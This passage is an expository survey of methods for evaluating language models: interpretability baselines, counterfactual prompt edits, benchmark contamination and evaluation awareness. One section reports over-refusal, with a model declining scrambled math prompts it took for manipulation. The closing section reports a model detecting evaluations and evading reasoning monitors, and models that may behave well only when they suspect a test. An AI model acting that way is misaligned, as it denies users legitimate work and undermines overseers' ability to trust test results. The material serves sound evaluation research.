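Several subcircuits had perfect scores on the first two tests, but only subcircuit 34 had the highest score on the last two. The useful evidence came from patching the units that the explanation treated as irrelevant. This still did not show how the units were connected, because versions of subcircuit 34 with the same units but different connections all scored the same.

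### When patching creates unnatural activations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often interventions push activations off-distribution. They examined three methods. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of learned features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, between the natural and altered activations. They then subtracted the distance obtained by comparing natural activations with themselves. All three methods produced off-distribution activations, even when the network's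 output was what the researchers expected.

An intervention can be harmless even if it creates activations that never occur naturally. Many units turn every negative number into 0, so replacing −1 with −5 just before such a unit has no effect. Or suppose two activations usually rise together, but later layers use only the sign of the second. A high value of the first and a low positive value of the second may never occur together naturally, but they produce the same output as two high values.

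Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how an unnatural activation can mislead. Its state consists of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. Each unit outputs 0 if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network classifies a state as A if the outputs sum to more than 0, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher might add this difference to a B state to see whether the network then classifies it as A.

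| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both B states to A. The first changes only because of unit 3, which is 0 for every natural state, so the intervention produces the expected answer by a route that the network never normally uses. The result therefore only appears to confirm that the researcher has found how the network represents the class.

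Such a change can also have a side effect that goes unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered first B state makes the network output a third class, C, when a separate context value is 0.9, but not when that value is low. No natural state produces C at 0.9.

Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the test in other contexts, moving altered states back towards natural ones, and reporting any units that become active only after an intervention. They also propose a remedy for distributed alignment search that adds a penalty during training. For each swap, the researcher averages natural states that have the variable values the altered state should have. The penalty increases with the altered state's distance from this average along the relevant coordinates.

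On artificial data with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of on behaviour reduced the distance to natural activations from 0.043 to 0.024. Interchange intervention accuracy barely changed, at 0.977 compared with 0.981. The penalty also improved accuracy when the researchers learned a rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another. They have tried the penalty only in simple settings and have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones.

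An average of natural states can also be an unsafe target. In the four-number network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a sum of 0, so the network classifies it as B.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

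*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It lists studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy cases, but not those in which the result is far better than chance and still no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

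The article therefore proposes comparing each finding with results from randomised copies of the network. If N is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N).

With 100 copies, of which four do at least as well, p is 5/101, or about 0.05.

The article applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One set predicted whether film reviews were positive from the layers of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly reset copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers do well on this task partly because they preserve much of the information in the words they receive.

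A third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. A probe on the model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. When the layers above had random weights, a probe on the last layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers explained more than probes on the random ones, most clearly near the last layer, so the trained layers had added some spatial information. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of the spatial information to the trained layers.

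Random guessing is a weak baseline here, much as predicting no change was in the gene experiments. Narrower comparisons include resetting a single block of layers, which shows whether a result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained copy, which shows whether the result needed the full training. Beating a random network is still an easy test, as the article acknowledges. It is evidence that training produced something relevant, but a wrong account of what training produced can also pass.

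### When several explanations survive

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate scores best under the chosen interventions and scoring rule. In the network with units A and B, three candidates tie on the usual faithfulness test: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out both together, which is the correct explanation, and leaves A alone and B alone tied. The two units play identical roles, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Adding interventions on each unit separately leaves only the correct explanation.

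In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. When the tester disables one unit, others may compensate, so a unit that normally contributes to the behavior can look unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues tried every candidate explanation in some toy networks and found many that fit but were incompatible with each other, including for random networks. Many circuits remained even after they required both faithfulness and the smallest possible size.

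Some researchers reply that a trained network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that finding this algorithm requires evidence that rules out the other candidates, though it does not deny that the algorithm exists. It recommends that researchers report every surviving explanation until they have that evidence.

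A related dispute concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the network's activations and swapping the values of either has matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues argued in 2025 that this criterion is too permissive. Under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear mapping can match any algorithm to a network, even one with random weights.

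If a layer's activations still contain the whole input, a flexible mapping could recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and produce new activations that give the required output. The swaps would then succeed even if the network never computes those variables.

Limiting the mapping to rotations makes this much harder, but assumes that the network stores its variables in a form that a rotation can isolate. Even then, a good score for one algorithm does not rule out a good score for another. The tester should run the same search on a randomised network and for a rival algorithm, then compare the results on swaps that the search did not use.

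### Scoring explanations by the effect of prompt edits

Researchers can also test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by changing the prompt. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a measure called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation misled the reader about the model's behaviour. In tests of GPT-4 and other models, explanations often led to wrong expectations, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate expectations.

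In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated such tests with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. An agent then edits the prompt to test possible causes and samples 30 new responses per edit. The question stays the same, so the behaviour's rate can be compared across edits. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards weak investigations.

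In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names were the main cause, since the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them a and b. Removing the surrounding code (93% errors) or adding a comment explaining what the parameters really do (73%) made little difference.

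Karvonen and colleagues score only the measured effects of the edits and don't assume that the agent's written explanations are correct. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they involve causes that the agent chose to test. A model without access to the result writes the description of each edit, so the wording can't reveal the answer. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. They kept 1,294 of these claims after balancing true and false ones and removing those with vague causes, effects that did not recur or edits that changed several things at once.

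They used these claims to evaluate three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active in them. A predictor model received the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. It had only this information in the baseline condition, but in the others it could also query one tool up to five times.

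The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
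| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

The predictors did use the tools. Each tool reversed 8% to 16% of Opus's answers. The natural-language autoencoder mostly shifted Opus towards predicting no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. The tools usually described both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

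Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing the input or the activations would come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The result therefore weakens causal claims based on reading activations alone, but it is not evidence against activation patching. Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, makes such causal claims in its reports on new models, for example that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues write that readers should treat these claims as only suggestive. They also note that most of the case studies lack a comparison with just reading the conversation.

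CHIVE may be an unfavourable test for these tools, because every behaviour in it has a cause that researchers can find by editing the prompt. Co-author Samuel Marks argues, in the discussion of the project's forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the tools are most promising when causes are difficult to find this way. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and researchers can't easily build a realistic situation in which it could do such harm. Marks still thought the tools could plausibly have helped on CHIVE, and became less confident in them when they didn't.

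Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether prompt edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including ones based on simulated safety audits rather than ordinary conversations. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8 given only the conversation.

The trained models also improved on a type of test absent from the training data, in which the prompt contains a hint and the model has to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. In one version, the hint was the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. With hints about exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model improved less on the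 opinion hints, recognising only 11% of the cases where they had mattered, up from none.

This ability does not seem to depend on a model's access to its own internal state. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong predictors less accurate, and they were often specific, confident and wrong.

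Other researchers can run CHIVE on new prompts and models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) did so with Qwen3.6-27B on two separate sets of 2,000 prompts. New prompts also matter for testers because Karvonen and colleagues have released their evaluation claims, which developers could now include in training data.

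## Reading results when a language model may have seen the test

Once a test is public, later language models may train on it. Vafa and colleagues could hold out routes from their taxi network because they had built its training set. Someone testing a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data, which may include much of the internet, so they can't be sure an item was held out.

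When a language model may have seen the test, both passes and failures are hard to interpret. The model may pass because it recalls the item or has trained on thousands of similar ones. It may fail even if its reasoning is sound, because the wording is unfamiliar, the numbers are harder, or it gives a remembered answer that doesn't fit the item.

### What a model may have met before

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These questions were easy to find online, but that doesn't show that any particular model trained on them. The true share online may be higher, since the search would have missed reworded copies.

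They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options word for word. Knowing the subject does little to help a model guess the exact wording of a wrong answer, so these matches are better evidence of contamination, although some wrong options are easy to guess.

A newly written test item may still resemble thousands that the model was trained on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on similar items from exposure to the test items themselves. It compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question step by step, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

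Such practice hardly weakens a pass as evidence that a model can solve school mathematics problems, since pupils practise too, but it greatly weakens a pass as evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Two edits with different predictions

The standard way to separate recall from reasoning is to make two edited versions of a known item, one that changes the correct answer and one that leaves it the same.

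*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easy to edit. Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch, so the average book has 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 pages. If the same stack contains eight books, the answer becomes 120. Changing Jack to Maria and the books to volumes leaves the answer at 160.

| How the model answers | Original | New names, answer still 160 | Eight books, answer now 120 |
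|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | right | right, if the memory survives the rewording | wrong, and probably 160 |
| Reasoning | right | right | right |

The edit that rewords a question but keeps its answer is a control. If changing the answer lowers a model's score by eight points and rewording alone lowers it by two, only the remaining six points can be due to the changed answer. The paired statistics described earlier show whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

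The table works best for a model that always recalls or always reasons, but real models may do both. A model might work out an answer and use a remembered one to catch its mistakes. After the numbers change, it would lose that check and make more errors, but few of those errors would match the old answer. A model might also reason correctly about the eight books but make an arithmetic error in the division.

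The table is even less useful if the model has practised on similar problems, because the model can then get all three columns right by applying a familiar pattern. To detect this, the tester has to change the structure of the problem, for example by giving the page count and asking for the thickness of the stack.

### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its drops

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each to make 50 new test sets, each with one variant of every template.

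Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names affected the models less than changing the numbers did. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

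In a separate test, researchers added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. Memorization can't easily explain the drop, because the correct answers had not changed. The researchers suggest that the training problems had contained only the information needed to solve them, so the models had learned to use every number in a problem.

The evidence from the templates is weaker than it first appears, because chance alone could produce the spread in scores. The best and worst of the 50 test sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each variant right, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it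 notable that scores varied at all when the steps needed were the same, but occasional arithmetic slips could cause this.

The agreement between 21 models is also weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score lower on the variants for that reason.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that many evaluations of language models lack the rigour needed to support their conclusions. They use GSM-Symbolic as a case study in statistical analysis.

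A year later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) published a fuller re-evaluation, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They retested 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, using a regression that gave each template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 variants of one problem did not count as 50 unrelated problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

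This doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Each model's starting score is still based on 100 original problems, and the 5,000 variants can't make it more precise. A real drop of a few points could easily go undetected in a single model.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. To adjust for this, Długosz and colleagues scored each problem by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with the numbers 5 and 20 scores 2, while one with 50 and 200 scores 4. In four of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant after this adjustment.

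The remaining differences seemed to have more than one cause. Each prompt began with eight worked examples, and the researchers changed how these were written.

- Gemma-2b still did worse on the variants after a simple rewording of the examples. The difference disappeared when the examples listed all the quantities before solving the problem, so the model may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
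- Phi-2's difference disappeared when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculation, which points to weak arithmetic.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a difference only with the original format, and larger numbers had little or no effect on them. The researchers could explain this only as reliance on learned patterns.

They present these causes as hypotheses. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. The 2026 forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly refer to the original paper. That paper is better evidence about how to design such a test than about what current models can do.

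### Real and invented people

Word problems about books and apples draw on little knowledge of the world. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. For each text, they wrote 12 questions and made ten versions with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text reported 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

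Replacing an article's real details with invented ones changes the answers to some questions but not others. For example, the answer to whether one event came before another would stay the same, because the new dates keep the original order. The table shows how scores on questions that required reasoning changed, in percentage points, after the replacement. For questions whose answers changed, the last column gives the share of failures in which the model gave the answer from the real article.

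| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Failures repeating the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 (significant) | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | −6.5 | −4.2 (significant) | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 | 3.2% |
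| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 (significant) | 2.5% |

All nine drops in the first column of results are statistically significant, compared with three in the second. Recall would produce this contrast, because a remembered answer is still correct when the answer hasn't changed. But a model that only recalled what it had learned about the real subject would usually fail by giving the real answer, and this happened in at most 3.2% of failures.

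The models may have relied on memory to help them reason, and made ordinary mistakes without it. Unfamiliar names may also make a text harder to process. On questions that only required finding a fact in the text, all nine models did worse when the answer changed, six of them significantly, so part of the drop is probably unrelated to reasoning. The two columns also come from different questions, and one set may be easier to guess.

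Another experiment by Tighidet and colleagues suggests that remembered facts can lower accuracy as well as raise it. They replaced only some of the details in the texts and kept the rest real. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Half-replaced texts contradict what a model has learned about the real names that remain, while fully invented texts contradict little of what it has learned.

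The effect is easy to miss in a strong model's overall score. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% with real details and 92.30% with invented ones. That drop of about 3.4 points raised its error rate from 4.33% to 7.70%, nearly 1.8 times as high. More reasoning did not remove the gap. GPT-OSS 20B had a gap of 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at its highest, although the differences between settings were not significant.

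### New numbers and scrambled text

An answer-changing edit is harder to judge if the tester starts from items a model has already solved. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic system that extracts the formula behind a word problem, chooses new small numbers and recalculates the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new version changes this to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

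The researchers edited only problems that GPT-OSS 120B had solved, and kept those that passed automatic checks. They then measured every model's drop from a baseline of 100%.

| Model | Original GSM8K | Edited GSM8K | Reported drop | Original MAWPS | Edited MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 88.4% | 96.6% |
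| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 94.5% | 98.3% |

The starting point of 100% is wrong for two of the models. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems. Even if all of these were among the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, Gemma's score on that group would be only 86%. If the edited problems were typical of the group, Gemma's drop would be at most about 12 points, less than half the reported figure. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1's drop would be at most about seven points instead of 19.

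GPT-OSS solved every problem in the group, but it might not do so again, which is a risk whenever a tester selects items that a model has already solved. On MAWPS, a set of simpler problems, all three models scored higher on the edited problems than on the full original set. The new numbers probably didn't make the problems easier, so the system must have kept easier ones. Barker and colleagues could have avoided these difficulties by reporting each model's score on the unedited versions of the same problems.

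Some researchers avoid using new numbers. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, object that when a model fails a problem with new numbers, the tester can't tell whether the error was in logic or calculation. They instead changed the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that leave the answer the same. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, alternated the words of two problems, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Where the change needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it.

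GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% on the scrambled prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two smaller models with public weights, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suggest that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts at manipulation. A tester who looked only at the score would have mistaken these refusals for mathematical errors.

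These edits also require the model to decode the text before solving the problem. Gemini solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran horizontally back and forth, but only 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was the same, so Gemini must have had trouble reading the vertical text. Asking each model to write out the decoded problem before solving it would show how many errors came from reading.

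A pass on this test also does not rule out recall. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions and were already public. A model that unscrambles a problem recovers its published wording and may recognise it.

A milder rewording can also mislead. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on the new versions. When the new wording referred to key terms indirectly, accuracy fell by seven points on average, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. GPT-4o may have depended less on the original wording, or it may have found its own phrasing easy. The sample is also small, and the same article gives the average drop across subjects as 11.5 points instead of seven.

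None of these studies tested models from late 2026. GPT-5.4's small loss suggests that scrambled competition problems may reveal little about the newest models' mathematical ability. MemoReason is more likely to remain informative, because even a model that scored above 95% made clearly more errors when the names and details were new.

### Taking away the written reasoning

If a model has memorised a test but can also solve it, the two edits won't reveal the memorisation, because the model will work out the new answers. Lan and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers say they trained it on GSM8K's training problems. With its usual written reasoning, the model solved 95.8% of a sample of those problems and 96.2% of versions with new wording and numbers.

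The researchers then forced each model to answer immediately. For models with public weights, they started the response with words that introduce the final answer, so the model had to complete it with a number. A model that had memorised a problem should do better on it than on an equally hard one with new numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

| Model | Problems | In training? | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
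|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | yes | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | yes | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | yes | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K | no | 16.0 | not tested | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K | no | 23.3 | not tested | 22.2 |

MATH contains competition problems, and GSM1K contains school problems published after both models were trained, so the models had no GSM1K answers to recall. Changing the numbers in GSM1K problems made no significant difference. On the training problems, much of the advantage remained after rewording but was lost when the numbers changed. The memory therefore links a problem's content to its answer, so a tester who only rewords problems can't rule out recall.

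The comparison with new numbers is essential because answering without written steps does not prove that a model memorised the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, 2026) found that some models solved about 20% of school problems in English, French and Chinese before writing any reasoning. They attribute this mainly to calculation inside the network, though they also found signs of partial memorisation. Such early answers were much rarer on competition problems.

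Lan and colleagues convert the difference between original and new problems into a score they call contamination confidence. They start from its p-value, p, and calculate

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and then score = B / (B + 1).

The formula applies when p is below about 0.37, and otherwise the score is 0.5. At p = 0.05, the score is 0.71. The score is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who beforehand thought contamination was as likely as not, so the name makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

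On MATH-500, a set of 500 of the competition problems, GPT-4o answered 38.0% of the originals and 32.9% of the altered versions without written reasoning, for a score of 0.98. GPT-5.1 answered 39.6% and 37.6%, for a score of 0.55. The researchers do not claim to know why the two models differ or what was in GPT-5.1's training data. They couldn't control the start of these models' responses, so they could only ask them to answer directly. They expect such requests to work less well as developers train models to reason before answering.

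A model may have memorised parts of a test without its ordinary score being too high. Qwen2.5-Math had clearly memorised training problems, yet with written reasoning it solved new versions just as well. Testers should remove the written reasoning to check whether the items were held out, and keep it but change the numbers to check whether the model can solve new problems. Experiments that deliberately add items to a model's training data can show how much the exposure changed its score.

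### When a model recognises that it is being tested

Training data also contain descriptions of tests, how researchers run them, and what counts as a good result, so a model can recognise an evaluation even if every item in it is new. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

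Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested may not matter much for a test of arithmetic. It matters more for claims about conduct, such as the claim that a model won't exceed its permissions. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a pass can be misleading. A failure can also be misleading, because the model may take a risk it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

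To adapt the two-edit method to this problem, the tester keeps the task and the correct behaviour the same and changes only the signs of a test, such as placeholder names, unusually tidy files or an obvious temptation. If the model's behaviour changes, the original result was partly a response to being tested. If it doesn't change, the tester needs a manipulation check, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. One such check is to count how often the model mentions an evaluation in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

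## Measuring what training exposure did

Editing test items can show that a model probably remembers some of them, but not how much remembering them raised its score. Measuring that requires estimating what the model would have scored without the exposure. Searching the training data supports only a rough estimate. Comparing scores on older and newer items, or testing the model on newly invented rules, can give a better one. The best estimates come from choosing at random which items go into training.

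### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in both a test item and a training document. A run of 13 words rarely recurs by accident, so a match of that length is fair evidence of copying.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and then searched for overlap between their test items and the training pool. Of their 450 logic items, 175 (39%) shared a 13-word sequence with the pool, while none of the mathematics or commonsense items did. They had drawn the logic items and some training data from the same collection of puzzles, and skipped the overlap check for that collection because they assumed it was only for testing.

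Removing the matching items changed the models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The uneven shifts suggest that some models had memorised far more than others. But a score can also change because the removed items were easier or harder than the rest, so the shift doesn't measure contamination alone.

A developer can go further by deleting the matching documents and retraining. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports using this approach to check whether copied test items explained the benefit of a method for selecting training data. The experiment removed 0.13% of 630 million rows of text and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch, but it would not have removed reworded copies.

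Overlap searches commonly miss paraphrased and translated benchmark items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched, but the report acknowledges that the search would miss such items.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss in the public training data of the Olmo 3 model. They looked for semantic duplicates, training items that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP (short programming tasks) and for 76% of problems in CodeForces (competition tasks). The most effective standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Their definition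 of a duplicate is broad and includes more general tasks whose solution covers the test item.

A model can score higher on a test because its training data was written in a similar style. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used models from the same commercial family to translate mathematics problems into Greek and to write training solutions. Their original model scored 95.6% on problems translated by people and 90.7% on problems translated by machine. Three versions trained on the solutions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. The two sets contained different problems, but a difference in difficulty should have affected all four models similarly. Training had probably adapted the three versions to the translator's style of Greek, which no search for overlapping text would detect.

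### Comparing items from before and after the cut-off

A tester who can't search the training data can compare a model's performance on items published before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) did this with forecasting questions. Models were more accurate on questions whose outcomes were already known at their cut-off, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Some of this advantage may come from the earlier questions being easier.

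A small difference between scores on earlier and later material doesn't rule out an effect of exposure either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did 1.6 points better on earlier periods, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. According to the paper, this interval doesn't limit how large the effect of contamination could be, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of their topics. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden change in six models' scores as it restricted a set of programming problems to later and later years. This is evidence against a large effect at one date, but exposure spread over many years could also change scores gradually.

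Grouping models by date is harder still. Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined 12 models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* and found that for 9 of 11 benchmarks, none was old enough to serve as an unexposed comparison. In a set of 69 models, the unexposed ones were few, old and weak. Their estimate of the effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the items.

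Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, made a better comparison using eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year. If copies of a benchmark had spread online after its release, models trained on pages from later years should have assigned higher probabilities to its correct answers. The researchers detected no such effect, but they searched only a small sample of the pages for copies, so they could not rule out contamination.

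A tester can reduce the problem of unequal difficulty by comparing how much each group's score drops after an edit. The figures in this example are invented:

| Items | Original | After the edit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Not seen in training | 82% | 76% | 6 points |

The original scores differ by 10 points, but the seen items may be easier. The 6-point drop on the unseen items can't be due to memory, so it is the ordinary effect of the edit. If the edit would have lowered scores on the seen items by the same amount without any exposure, the estimated effect of exposure is the rest of their 14-point drop, or 14 − 6 = 8 points.

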